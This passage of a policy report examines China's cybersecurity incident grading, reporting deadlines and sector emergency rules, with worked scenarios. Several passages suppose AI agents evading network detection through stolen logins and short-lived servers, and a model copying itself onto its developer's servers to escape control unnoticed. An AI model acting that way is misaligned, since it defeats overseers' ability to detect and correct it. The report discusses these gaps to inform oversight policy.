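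| Relatively major; yellow | Four hours | The provincial communications administration, with a copy to CNCERT; also MIIT if a relatively major incident crosses provincial borders |
| General | Monthly, within the first five working days of the next month | CNCERT, with a copy to the provincial communications administration |
| Blue | Five working days | CNCERT, with a copy to the provincial communications administration |

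CNCERT is the main recipient of reports on small matters and gets copies of reports on serious ones. Publication also depends on severity. MIIT must review information on the three higher levels before the ministry or CNCERT publishes it. CNCERT can issue blue warnings on its own judgement and compiles general incidents into a monthly summary.

Because the rules concern telecoms networks, they can set numerical thresholds for many of the levels. A single botnet is especially major if it contains at least a million internet addresses and has an especially serious effect on society. The thresholds for major and relatively major are 500,000 and 100,000 addresses, with correspondingly smaller effects. An operator's internet outage is especially major if at least a million of its users lose access for an hour or more.

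Denial-of-service attacks, backdoors and unauthorised access cannot reach the top level. They can be graded major at most, and only if they affect a nationally important system and have a major effect on society. A skilled intruder, human or AI, who breaks into one sensitive network from one machine would therefore rank below a large but crude botnet, although officials could still use the broader tests in the 2017 plan to raise the grade.

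It is unclear how much influence the 2009 notification rules still have. The ministry's 2017 measures, which took effect in January 2018, replaced two older mechanisms, one for botnets and one for malicious software on phones, but did not replace the notification rules. Companies may by now give more attention to the 2025 reporting measures, which apply well beyond telecoms.

### From a signal to a block

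Under the 2017 measures, a company that finds a threat in its own systems must deal with it immediately. If the threat involves others, the company must submit what it knows to MIIT and the provincial communications administration in a set format. A security company would have to do this if, for example, it found an address that seemed to be controlling thousands of hijacked cameras. The measures also provide for a national platform for sharing such information, which CNCERT is responsible for building and running.

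The telecoms authorities then ask CNCERT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a research institute under MIIT) or another specialist body to verify the report and recommend a response. Analysts might run the malicious program on an isolated machine to see whether it contacts the suspect address. They would also want to know who else uses the address, because blocking an address that hosts hundreds of ordinary websites would do a lot of damage. Under the measures, verification should be scientific, fair and prompt, but it has no deadline.

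CNCERT's finding is only a recommendation, which MIIT or the provincial administration reviews before deciding what to do. The authority can tell telecoms operators, internet companies and domain registrars to block or stop serving an address, a domain, an email account or a phone number. It can also tell a network service provider to remove malicious programs, and tell the provider of a faulty or compromised service to repair it. If the repair concerns a Party or government body or critical infrastructure, the authority must also inform the organisation's superiors and the cyberspace administration. This requirement appears in the Chinese text but not in DigiChina's English translation.

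The authority normally sends notices in writing, but in an emergency it can telephone first and send the written notice later. The companies must act within the time the notice allows and report back, and the specialist body that verified the threat checks the result. A company that ignores a notice faces a summons, a warning or a fine under the Cybersecurity Law.

Anyone who objects to a block has ten working days to appeal to the authority that ordered it. The authority then has 30 working days to reply, according to the Chinese text (the English translation gives ten). That is a long time for a business whose address is blocked by mistake. It may be tolerable for a single address, but harder to accept if the same procedure took a widely used AI service offline.

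CNCERT also handles incidents less formally. According to its profile, once it has enough evidence that an incident is real, it works through standing arrangements with internet providers, domain registrars and security companies in China and abroad. It tells the person who reported the incident whether it has accepted the case, why if it has refused, and the outcome. According to the profile, CNCERT gives priority to incidents that threaten the running of the internet, affect many users, involve critical infrastructure or government bodies, or greatly affect society.

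These procedures are for everyday threats. If an incident causes or could cause serious harm to society, the 2017 measures require it to be handled under the national and telecoms emergency plans. The same analysts would still do much of the technical work, but the response would follow the levels and command arrangements in those plans.

### Two cases

In September 2012 Microsoft announced that it had found malicious software called Nitol in counterfeit copies of Windows. Infected machines took their instructions through the domain 3322.org. Microsoft then took control of the domain, which hosted more than 560 types of malware across more than 70,000 subdomains, according to *Cyber Attacks and Countermeasures* by CNCERT's Yunwei Zhao (2018). Zhao wrote that CNCERT helped Microsoft reach a settlement with BitComm, the Chinese company behind the domain, and that the malicious addresses then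 led to a server that CNCERT managed.

Such a server is called a sinkhole. An infected machine keeps contacting the address where it expects instructions, but now reaches CNCERT, which sends none. The attacker loses control of the machine, and CNCERT records each machine that makes contact. It can pass these records on to operators, who can tell the owners. The method depends on the attacker running everything through a few addresses that somebody else can seize.

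CNCERT used a different method in early 2018 against attacks through Memcached, a program that many websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. Attackers sent small requests to exposed Memcached servers and forged the victim's address as the sender, so the servers sent their much larger replies to the victim. These servers belonged to uninvolved organisations that had configured them badly.

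According to the World Internet Conference (2022), CNCERT identified and checked the addresses of such servers in 22 countries and regions, then worked with Chinese operators, cloud companies and response teams elsewhere to deal with them. In March 2018 it published an advisory with suggested remedies. CNCERT was one of the organisations that founded the World Internet Conference, so this account is close to a self-assessment, and it gives no figure for how many servers stopped taking part. Still, the sequence of steps is what one would expect from the rules.

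In both cases CNCERT needed a list of machines and the cooperation of the people responsible for them, but it did not need to know who the attackers were.

### The vulnerability database and the industry alliances

CNCERT also operates the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), a shared register of weaknesses in software and hardware. Such a database normally records which products and versions have a flaw, how serious it is, and how to fix it. A hospital that runs an affected program can then install the fix before anyone attacks. CNCERT published a CNVD report every week in 2023. MIIT has its own platform for vulnerability reports, so someone who finds a flaw may have to deal with both.

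The CNVD would help with flaws in the software around an AI model, such as a program that lets strangers send commands to an AI agent. It would help much less with a dangerous ability of the model itself, because a detailed entry could attract people who want to misuse the ability.

CNCERT started two industry alliances, the Anti Network-Virus Alliance of China and the China Cyber Threat Governance Alliance. Neither its profile nor its entry for 2023 gives the number of members, so their reach is hard to judge. The 2017 measures encourage this kind of work and allow companies to monitor and deal with threats through industry self-discipline or technical cooperation, if they take responsibility for their actions and report the results to the telecoms authorities. Members of such an alliance can remove a malicious program from their own services without waiting for an official notice.

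An alliance might be the quickest part of the system to adapt to AI. Model developers and cloud companies could agree to tell each other about accounts that use models to attack networks, and each could close those accounts under its own terms of service. They would have to trust one another with commercially sensitive information, which is probably why it helps to have a body like CNCERT as an intermediary.

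### What CNCERT publishes

CNCERT's latest substantial account of its work covers 2023. That year CNCERT published 52 weekly reports in Chinese and emailed them to more than 400 organisations and individuals. It also published 52 weekly reports in English, 52 on vulnerabilities, and eight articles on cybersecurity threats in journals and magazines. It launched a competition in crowdsourced security testing at its twentieth annual conference.

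The most recent figure for CNCERT's caseload dates from 2022, when China Daily's *The shining stars of cyberspace forging a digital future* put it at more than 100,000 incidents a year. The figure has no breakdown, so it could include many altered web pages and phishing sites that took minutes to handle. It is weak evidence of how often CNCERT deals with anything on the scale of a national emergency.

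CNCERT does seem to publish less about its work than it once did, although the evidence is incomplete. In its entry for 2023, CNCERT wrote that it had published weekly, monthly and annual reports, but its table lists only articles and the weekly reports. The entry also contains no count of incidents, infected machines or altered websites. In the same volume, Malaysia's agency reported 5,917 incidents and gave the number of its advisories and alerts. CNCERT does not appear to have made comparable annual totals public for 2024 or later.

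CNCERT may well produce fuller reports for officials than for the public, but outside researchers cannot check whether detection is getting faster or whether a new kind of incident is becoming common. If AI agents began to account for a noticeable share of intrusions in China, one of the better ways to find out would be a published data series that counts them separately, which CNCERT does not seem to have.

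### What CNCERT cannot observe

CNCERT's methods work when an event leaves a recognisable trace on a network or when somebody reports it. Each of the three kinds of AI emergency can happen without leaving such a trace.

An AI agent that breaks into other organisations is the most visible of these AI incidents. The sensors have a fair chance of noticing an agent that scans thousands of machines or uses a known malicious program. But an agent that logs in over an encrypted connection with a stolen password looks much like an employee working from home. An agent could also rent a new server for each target, so no address would stay in use long enough to be worth listing. CNCERT would probably learn of such attacks from the victims. It could then trace the addresses, but if they belonged to a large cloud platform, blocking them would also cut off the platform's other customers. It would be better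 for the developer to stop the agent, but CNCERT would first have to identify the developer.

A released model that helps someone make a biological weapon is much harder to detect. On the network, downloading it looks like a large file transfer. Once the model is on a person's own computer, it can answer questions without an internet connection. Nothing on the 2017 list of threats describes this case well, and even the residual clause covers only threats to cybersecurity.

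A model that copies itself onto servers inside its developer's own data centre is hard to detect for a different reason. Traffic between machines in one building need not cross a telecoms operator's network, where outside sensors could pick it up. The company that runs the data centre may notice a busy server, but that is normal, and under the 2009 rules it is supposed to report malicious code and attacks, so it has no particular reason to ask whether its customer meant to start the job.

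CNCERT would also struggle to verify a report of such an event. Its analysts can test a suspect program or check where an address leads, but to find out whether a model has escaped its developer's control, they would need the developer's logs, access to the model, and probably help from the engineers who trained it. The 2017 measures oblige companies to help the authorities look up the owners of addresses and domains, which is far less than CNCERT would need. The Cybersecurity Law allows provincial and national departments to demand information when the risk of an incident rises, but officials must first know that there is something to ask about.

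The 2017 measures do not close this gap, because a company that finds a problem confined to its own systems has to fix it but does not have to submit it to the sharing platform. The 2009 rules go further for portals and search engines, which must report systems that somebody has broken into or taken over. An online AI service might have a similar duty if it held the relevant telecoms licence. Even then, its lawyers could argue that nobody had broken in, since the model was already inside the company's systems. Without a report from the developer, one of its employees or its data centre, CNCERT would probably learn of the event only once the model began to affect somebody else's network.

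## How incidents must be reported since November 2025

Far more organisations must now report incidents than under the 2009 telecoms rules. CAC issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the 2025 reporting measures) on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to everyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including banks, hospitals, online shops and AI services.

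According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the measures create no new substantive obligations, because the Cybersecurity Law and two laws on data already required operators to report incidents. But the Cybersecurity Law required only that they report "according to the rules", and CAC said in its official questions and answers that it issued the measures partly to spell out those rules. It also wanted earlier reports so that officials could limit the damage, and it pointed to similar duties in the United States, the European Union, Australia and India.

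### Which incidents an operator has to report

The measures define an incident much as the 2017 plan does, but they also include harm to "business applications", a phrase that could cover an AI model running inside an online service.

An operator that learns of an incident must grade it using the annex to the measures. It must report any incident graded "relatively major" or higher, according to the English text in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) and Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* interpret the threshold the same way.

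Yang (2025), in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, was a little more cautious because he found no explicit exemption for general incidents. He noted that the official reporting website offered only the three higher levels, which suggests that general incidents are exempt, but thought that careful companies might report them anyway. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, reproduces the form from the official phone service in its guide for Japanese companies, *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), and that form has a box for general incidents. The box is probably for voluntary reports, since JETRO also concludes that general incidents are exempt.

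The annex keeps the qualitative tests of the 2017 plan and adds figures as examples of incidents that meet them. The table gives the main figures, following Yang's English version. A prefecture is the administrative unit below a province, usually a large city and its surroundings.

| Measure of harm | Especially major | Major | Relatively major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure stops completely | Over 6 hours | Over 1 hour | Over 10 minutes |
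| Critical information infrastructure loses its main functions | 24 hours or more | Over 3 hours | Over 30 minutes |
| Share of the population whose work or daily life suffers | Over 50% of a province | Over 50% of a prefecture | Over 30% of a prefecture |
| People who lose water, power, transport or similar services | Over 10 million | Over 1 million | Over 100,000 |
| People whose personal information leaks | 100 million or more | Over 10 million | Over 1 million |
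| Direct economic loss | Over 100 million yuan (about $15 million) | Over 20 million yuan | Over 5 million yuan |

JETRO gives the same figures as Yang for infrastructure, personal information and money at the top two levels. For relatively major infrastructure outages, JETRO gives 30 minutes and two hours, while Yang gives 10 and 30 minutes. An infrastructure operator would be wise to use the shorter times until it has checked the Chinese annex.

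CAC raised at least one threshold before it issued the measures. Under the December 2023 draft, an incident reached the highest level if it disrupted the lives of 30% of a province's population, but the final text requires 50%.

The annex also sets thresholds for hacked websites that spread illegal or harmful information. For a provincial government's website, the incident is "especially major", the top grade, once the material gets a million views or 100,000 reposts, or stays on the homepage for six hours. A leak of personal information has to involve 100 million people to reach the same grade. Officials evidently regard political embarrassment as a serious harm in itself. An AI agent that defaced one prominent website could reach the top grade quite easily.

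An incident's severity rating often depends more on whether the system is critical information infrastructure than on what happened to it. If the provincial hospital in the earlier ransomware example ran such infrastructure, a complete outage of more than six hours would be rated especially major. If it did not, officials would have to consider how many patients lost care and how much money the hospital lost, and the attack might not even be rated relatively major.

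### Deadlines and the route to Beijing

The reporting deadline depends on who runs the network. The third column gives the deadlines for the officials who receive a report, and these apply only to major and especially major incidents. The last column gives the total time for both steps.

| Operator | First report | Officials pass it on | Longest time before CAC knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | Within 1 hour, to the regulator that protects the sector's infrastructure and to the police | Within 30 minutes, to CAC and the MPS | 1.5 hours |
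| Central Party and government departments and their directly affiliated bodies | Within 2 hours, to the department's own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to CAC | 3 hours |
| Everyone else | Within 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to CAC; the province also informs other departments at its own level | 5 hours |

A city government is in the last group because the two-hour rule covers only central bodies. An AI developer would normally be in that group too, unless regulators had designated its systems as critical. JETRO's guide lists the half-hour and one-hour limits as deadlines for companies, but CAC's explanation shows that they apply to the officials.

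The reporting period begins when the operator discovers the incident or otherwise becomes aware of it, according to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*. An operator therefore does not miss the deadline merely because an intruder stayed hidden for three months. It is less clear whether time spent grading the incident counts toward the deadline. The official form refers to matters that an operator cannot determine "within 4 hours of the incident", which suggests that it does, so a company that waits for a firm grade before starting to count risks reporting late.

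Operators must also tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime, and must follow any reporting rules of their own industry. According to Hunton, a Chinese company must also report an incident abroad if it affects data the company sent out of China. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules.

Operators' contracts must also require the firms that maintain or secure their systems to report incidents. Those firms have to tell the operator, not the authorities. If a maintenance contractor noticed a model using machines that nobody had assigned to it, the contractor would have to tell the developer, who could still decide that there was nothing to report.

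### The first report and the final one

A full report describes the affected organisation and system, the time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far and the measures taken. It also covers how the incident may develop, its probable cause, clues about the attacker and the weaknesses used, the planned next steps, any request for help, and whether the operator has preserved the evidence. In a ransomware case, it includes the sum demanded, the method of payment and the date.

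Few companies could establish all of that in four hours. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause or how the incident is likely to develop can first send the basic facts about the organisation, the system, the harm and the measures it has taken, and add the rest later. Yang and Zhong Lun understand the article to require the rest "in a timely manner". The official form sets a limit of 72 hours after the first report. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours, which is probably an error. The operator must also report important new facts as they emerge.

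The operator submits a final report through the same channel within 30 days of finishing its response. The report covers causes, emergency measures, harm, responsibility, corrections and lessons. Under the 2017 plan, officials also have 30 days for their own investigation, so the two accounts may arrive at about the same time. An operator that is still repairing its systems can delay the final report, because the 30 days start only when the response ends.

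### The 12387 hotline and CNCERT

Operators can report incidents through the national hotline 12387, a website, email, fax, a WeChat mini program or CNCERT's own WeChat account. The website and email address use CNCERT's domain, so CNCERT almost certainly runs the technical side of the system, although CAC describes the channels as belonging to the cyberspace authorities in general.

This gives CNCERT a much wider source of information than its own sensors and the telecoms companies. It may also get reports to Beijing sooner, because CNCERT could in principle see what a company files on the website as soon as the provincial office does. The faster route is a guess, since neither the measures nor CAC's explanation describes how the platform distributes reports.

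The measures also encourage other organisations and individuals to report relatively major or worse incidents through these channels. The form has separate fields for the organisation where the incident happened and the person reporting it. An engineer at an AI company could therefore report an incident through the hotline even if managers would not. None of the measures' fourteen articles protects that engineer from dismissal, which makes reporting much less attractive.

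### Penalties and leniency

The measures set no fines of their own and refer to existing laws. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, an operator that fails to report can be warned and fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $7,500). The fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or if the failure endangers cybersecurity. For the worst consequences, the maximum is 10 million yuan for the company and 1 million for the managers and staff responsible. The maximum for operators of critical infrastructure was previously 1 million yuan, according to a commentary on the amended law by Fang Yu (方禹).

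If an incident involves personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue in grave cases. But many possible AI emergencies involve no personal information, and a developer deciding whether to report one would be weighing the burden of reporting against much smaller fines.

A company and its responsible staff face heavier punishment if they report an incident late, leave things out, lie or conceal it, and serious harm follows. Officials who fail to pass reports on are also liable. The authorities have discretion to reduce or waive a penalty, but only if the operator took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the harm and reported on time. This leniency is therefore most valuable to companies with good security. A company that knows its precautions were poor has little assurance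 that reporting will reduce its penalty, and its incident may well be the one that officials most need to hear about.

### A data theft at 09:00

Suppose an intruder finishes copying the customer database of an online shop in Zhejiang province at 09:00 on a Monday. The shop's systems are not critical infrastructure. No reporting deadline has started, because nobody at the company knows about the theft.

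At 09:40 an engineer sees an alert about an unusually large export. On a cautious reading, the reporting period starts with this alert, so the company has until 13:40. By late morning its staff have found that the database held the names and telephone numbers of 12 million people, which makes the incident major. They report the theft to the police and, by 13:40, send the basic facts to the provincial cyberspace office.

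The province then has until 14:40 to inform CAC, and informs other provincial departments at the same time. Even if everyone meets their deadlines, CAC might first hear of the theft more than five and a half hours after it happened. The company has until 13:40 on Thursday to supply details it did not know on Monday, such as how the intruder got in. Its final report is due 30 days after it finishes dealing with the theft.

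If the shop had been critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police would have known by 10:40, and CAC and the MPS by 11:10. If the database had held 900,000 people's details, the company would probably not have had to report under the measures. The duty to report can therefore depend on the company's own first count of the people affected, which it has an interest in keeping low.

### What the measures mean for AI systems

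Neither the articles of the measures nor the thresholds mention AI systems, and the types of incident on the form include malicious programs, network attacks, rule violations and "abnormal" incidents but nothing specific to AI. When CAC issued the measures, CNCERT's deputy chief engineer, Yan Hanbing, linked them to sophisticated hacking groups and frequent data leaks, according to Zhong Lun.

If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the victim's duty to report depends on the harm, as with any intrusion. The developer's duty is much less certain. The form asks about the organisation where the incident happened, which suggests that the victim must report. A developer that found its agent inside somebody else's network could argue that it had no incident of its own.

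An AI model that has escaped its developer's control but done no damage is as hard to grade under these rules as under the 2017 plan. A conscientious developer could grade the event "relatively major" under the annex's catch-all criterion for other serious threats, while a reluctant one could decide in good faith that there was nothing to report.

Theft of a model's parameters is closer to the ordinary cases, but the data test in the annex covers core data, important data and personal information, and no longer mentions the "important sensitive information" of the 2017 plan. Regulators define the legal category of "important data", so the developer's duty to report could depend on whether they had placed the model in it.

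### No duty to tell the public

All of these reports go to the authorities, and the measures do not require operators to announce incidents or CAC to publish what it receives. However, as JETRO explains, the Data Security Law requires organisations to tell users about data security incidents, and the Personal Information Protection Law requires them to notify individuals whose information has leaked. Under the latter law, a company does not have to notify individuals if its measures have effectively prevented harm, unless the authorities require it to.

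The online shop would therefore have to tell its customers, but not its competitors, journalists or the makers of similar software. Other organisations at risk from the same intruder would depend on CAC or CNCERT to warn them. That can work well when officials recognise the wider danger. But outside researchers, who would have no right to see the report, might recognise an unfamiliar failure in an AI model sooner than officials would.

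### The first year

It is unclear how many reports the 12387 channels have received or whether any company has paid a fine for reporting late. The number of reports may be small. JETRO expected that Japanese companies in China would seldom have to report, because they hold limited amounts of important data and personal information.

The police have publicised enforcement of the related duty to protect systems. In October 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau described three cases from Fujian province. In one, staff at a medical institution had copied more than 1,800 work records onto a poorly protected computer. In another, a company had left its visitor register without security measures. Police imposed penalties in both cases, although the bureau described no theft in either and both fall far below the reporting threshold of a million people.

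In the third case, attackers took over a company's telephone system through a neglected test server and used it to make calls. Police noticed the strange outgoing calls, inspected the company and penalised it for failing to protect the server. The notice does not mention whether the company knew about the intrusion or had reported it. It tells other companies to report attacks to the local police at once, but the 2025 reporting measures require an ordinary company to report first to the provincial cyberspace office. A company that followed only the police advice could miss the four-hour deadline for that report.

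## How telecoms, industry, finance and critical infrastructure respond

The 2025 reporting measures set out how news of an incident reaches Beijing, but not who handles the incident. Below the top response level of the 2017 plan, the province or ministry concerned runs the response, and ministries have written their own rules for this. Telecoms, industry and finance each have a set, and operators of critical infrastructure have further duties. An AI plan would involve the same choice between one national command and many sector ones.

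### Telecoms

MIIT issued its emergency plan for the public internet on 14 November 2017, less than five months after CAC published the national plan. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *Contingency Plans on Public Internet Safety Emergency*, lists MIIT's plan as still valid. The plan applies to telecoms carriers, domain name registries and internet companies. According to USITO's *MIIT Issues Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet*, it also covers companies that run industrial internet platforms, which connect factory machines to online services.

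MIIT's plan has the usual four levels, but with concrete triggers that the national plan lacks. *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the main ones. An incident is especially major if users across the country cannot reach the internet, if the system that looks up .cn addresses slows down sharply, if the information of more than 100 million users leaks, or if a virus breaks out nationwide. The thresholds are several provinces or 10 million users for a major incident, one province or 1 million users for a relatively major one, and one city or 100,000 users for a general one.

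An engineer can check most of these triggers quickly. CAC used the same three figures for leaks in the 2025 reporting measures, so a carrier that loses its customers' data should reach the same grade under both. The grading of outages is less consistent. The 2009 notification rules class an outage as especially major once a million of a carrier's users lose access for an hour, but the 2017 telecoms plan classes the loss of a whole province's access as only relatively major, even if tens of millions of people live there. The newer plan probably determines the response, but a carrier that consulted the older rules would report the same outage as much more serious.

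Companies must report an incident immediately to the provincial communications administration and to an emergency response office that works under CAC and MIIT. They state when it began, how far they think it reaches, the risks and what they have done so far. The officials then choose a response level and can order a company to add bandwidth, filter hostile traffic, close ports, install fixes, switch to backup data or temporarily shut down systems. The national plan contains almost nothing this specific. After a large leak, the company must also promptly tell its users and advise them on how to limit the damage.

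MIIT's own institutes and CNCERT probably supply much of the technical support, since MIIT addressed its 2017 threat-monitoring measures to them. A few months after MIIT wrote its plan, a reform moved CNCERT's parent centre to CAC, so MIIT now depends on another agency's analysts for part of the work.

The telecoms plan is narrower than the national one in that it covers only incidents caused by attacks, intrusions, malicious programs and the like. MIIT handles failures in the ordinary running of networks separately. A 2025 notice on gov.cn, the government's website, told carriers and internet companies to prevent such failures and keep improving their accident plans. An AI agent that broke into a carrier's network would clearly come under the emergency plan. If a carrier's own AI agent took the network down by mistake while managing it, officials would have to decide whether that was an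 attack or an accident.

### Industry

Factories, power stations and waterworks use industrial control systems, the computers and software that operate physical machinery. MIIT's *Guide to Emergency Management of Information Security Incidents in Industrial Control Systems* took effect on 1 July 2017. The guide defines an incident as an event that seriously harms, or could seriously harm, a control system or its data and affects production. The cause can be human action, a defect, a fault or a natural disaster. Because no attack is necessary, an AI program that wrongly shut down a production line could count.

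The company bears the main responsibility. It must respond at once to an actual or possible incident, and it can ask the authorities for technical help if its own staff cannot cope. MIIT supervises remotely but can send a team to the site. The main technical body is the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, which collects monitoring reports from local officials and companies, analyses them and passes the results to MIIT. Industry therefore has its own monitoring centre in addition to CNCERT.

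The guide requires companies and local officials to report developments promptly, and the company must send MIIT a written summary within 30 days of ending its response and restoring the system. MIIT, local officials and companies must all write plans and rehearse them "regularly", but the guide doesn't specify how often. It has no incident levels, warning colours or deadlines measured in hours, and none of its 25 articles contains a penalty.

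The guide's rules are strictest during politically sensitive periods, such as important national meetings. Officials can then require reports around the clock even when nothing has happened, and companies should in principle not adjust or upgrade their control systems. Restricting changes reduces the risk of a botched one during the meeting, but it could also leave a known flaw open until the period ends.

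MIIT added an emergency plan for data security incidents in October 2024. It has been in force on a trial basis since 1 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented MIIT emergency plan for data security incidents*. Under the plan, an incident occurs when somebody alters, damages, leaks, or unlawfully obtains or uses data in a way that endangers national security, the public interest or the rights of people and organisations (summarised in Mok 2024, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Contingency Plan for Data Security Incidents*).

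According to Rajah & Tann's *PRC Issues Emergency Response Plan for Data Security Incidents for Trial Implementation*, a company that discovers an incident must immediately grade it and, if it is relatively major or worse, immediately report it to the local industry regulator. MIIT's leading group for cybersecurity directs the work nationally, and designated support institutions help with monitoring, response and tracing attackers. After a major or especially major incident, the company must investigate the cause, assign responsibility and send the regulator a summary.

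A company must also report when it believes that a relatively major incident may occur, a duty the 2025 reporting measures do not include. An AI developer within MIIT's field that found its model's parameters on a poorly protected server would thus have something to report before anyone had copied them. But because the duty concerns data, the developer would have nothing to report under this plan if its model developed a dangerous ability while the parameters remained secure.

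### Finance

Financial companies have the most precise deadlines and the most regulators of the three sectors. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, supervises payments, credit records and interbank markets. The National Financial Regulatory Administration supervises banks and insurers. The securities regulator has had its own cybersecurity rules since 2023.

The central bank's incident reporting measures took effect on 1 August 2025. According to Clifford Chance's *The People's Bank of China Data and Cyber Security Measures* (2025), a company sends a brief report within one hour and a full one within 24 hours for any incident rated relatively major or worse. During a major or especially major incident, it also sends an update every two hours until the response ends. A general incident needs no immediate report unless it attracts wide public or media attention.

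According to Clifford Chance, the first hour under the central bank's rule starts when the incident occurs, whereas the 2025 reporting measures count from its discovery. Read literally, the central bank's rule would make a company late in reporting any intrusion that stayed hidden for more than an hour, so the central bank probably means discovery too.

The financial regulator has required reports of data incidents since the end of 2024, and in July 2026 it published draft rules for cybersecurity incidents in general. Han Kun compared the three sets of deadlines:

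| Stage | Central bank, cybersecurity incidents | Financial regulator, data incidents | Financial regulator, draft for cybersecurity incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1 hour, if relatively major or worse | 2 hours, whatever the grade | 2 hours, if relatively major or worse |
| Full written report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Updates every 2 hours | Major and especially major | Especially major only | Especially major only |
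| Final report | 10 working days after the response | 5 working days after | 5 working days after |

A company that cannot finish its final report to the central bank on time may send a preliminary report and promise a date for the final one, in principle no later than 40 working days after the response.

The central bank's thresholds are also much lower than the national ones. A leak of 50,000 people's personal information counts as "relatively major", as does a leak of 500 records about people's credit or property. The national reporting measures of 2025 set the threshold for personal information at 1 million people. A payment company that leaked 60,000 customers' details would therefore have an hour to tell the central bank, but might have no duty to tell the cyberspace office.

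Under the financial regulator's draft, an incident's grade depends heavily on how long a service stops. An outage that halts business in two or more provinces is major after half an hour and especially major after three hours. An outage confined to one province becomes especially major after six hours. Caixin's *China Proposes Strict Cybersecurity Rules for Banks, Insurers* (2026) reported that the draft would make top executives accountable for severe outages and leaks and require institutions to notify users in the most serious cases.

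Drill requirements also differ. The central bank's data security rules require companies that hold "important data" to run a drill every year and other companies to run one every three years. The financial regulator's draft requires a drill every year and extends the requirement to important contractors. Chongqing's local financial regulator must rehearse the plan for its own systems once a year and report the results to the city's cyberspace office.

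On 3 July 2026 the four national financial authorities (the central bank, the financial regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration) published a joint draft of basic cybersecurity rules for the whole financial sector. In an earlier commentary, Han Kun expected the joint rules to align requirements that the authorities had set separately, and to improve coordination and information sharing between them. The comment periods for this draft and the financial regulator's own draft closed in August. The joint rules would not replace other authorities' rules, so a bank would still have to report to CAC where the general measures require it, and to the police if it suspects a crime.

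### Critical infrastructure

Critical information infrastructure overlaps with the other three sectors, since a carrier's main network, a power station's control system or a bank's payment system can be designated as such. Under the State Council's regulations on protecting it, which took effect on 1 September 2021, the MPS guides and supervises the work and CAC coordinates it. Each sector's regulator acts as its "protecting department" and must write a sector emergency plan that follows the national one, hold regular drills, and help operators respond to incidents, with technical support if they need it.

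The MPS had already described much of this division in its *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), which DigiChina published in translation. Under the opinions, each protecting department writes criteria for what counts as critical, files them with the MPS, applies them, and notifies the operators and the MPS of the results. Cloud platforms, large data platforms and industrial control systems that meet the criteria should be on the list. Each operator must have a specialised security body, and the head of the organisation bears overall responsibility.

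Operators report incidents to the protecting department and the police at the same time, so a delay at one does not keep the other from finding out. But the two may have different priorities, because the department is responsible for the service and the police for finding the culprit. Operators must also defend their networks in exercises that the MPS leads.

The designation could matter for AI because regulators can change the list without new legislation. If they added a large AI company's platform, the company would have to report incidents within an hour and rehearse its emergency plan. The first difficulty would be choosing its protecting department, because the sectors named in 2020 include energy, transport, water and finance but not AI. The nearest is "public telecommunications and information services".

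### The rules side by side

| Sector | Lead body | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Drills | Technical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | MIIT, through an office that it shares with CAC | Loss of access, failing domain names or websites, leaks, virus outbreaks | Immediately | Required; no fixed interval found | Probably CNCERT and MIIT's institutes |
| Industrial control systems | MIIT and local industry departments | Serious harm, or the risk of it, to a control system | Promptly | "Regularly" | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center |
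| Industrial data | MIIT's leading group for cybersecurity | A relatively major data incident, or the prospect of one | Immediately | Required; no fixed interval found | Designated support institutions |
| Finance | The central bank and the financial regulator, each for its own field | People affected, data lost, length of outage | 1 hour (central bank); 2 hours (financial regulator) | Every year or every three years | Mainly the company's own staff and contractors |
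| Critical infrastructure | The protecting department, under MPS supervision | A relatively major incident | 1 hour | Regular, for departments and operators | Arranged by the protecting department |

Of these rules, only those for finance and critical infrastructure set the first deadline in hours, probably because an outage in those sectors can do harm within minutes. The rules for factories are the loosest, perhaps because MIIT wrote them first, for companies that often had no security staff. But a failed control system can injure people, and it is hard to see why a leak of 500 credit records has a deadline in hours when a chemical plant's loss of control over its valves does not.

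### A cloud failure that stops payments

Suppose a large payment company runs its systems on a cloud company's servers, and neither company is critical infrastructure. At 10:00 on a Friday the cloud platform fails, and 12 million people in two provinces can no longer pay with their phones. Both companies notice at once and suspect an attack.

The cloud company must inform the provincial communications administration immediately. The payment company must send its brief report to the central bank by 11:00. If the failure also stops some banks' own services, those banks must report to the central bank by 11:00 too, and under the July draft would have until noon to tell the financial regulator. The cloud company and the payment company must each report to the provincial cyberspace office by 14:00 and promptly tell the police. A bank in Beijing might also face a two-hour limit, which the central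 bank's Beijing branch has drafted for system outages with a major effect on society. For an operator of critical infrastructure, the 14:00 deadline would become 11:00.

The recipients might grade the incident differently. The central bank would rate it especially major because it affects more than 10 million people. The 2025 reporting measures would probably give the same grade, since the English version by Morgan Lewis counts disruption to shopping along with water, power and transport. Under the financial regulator's draft, the incident would be major until 13:00 and especially major after that. Under the telecoms plan, it might be only relatively major, since everyone can still get online and the failure looks most like an outage of some important websites.

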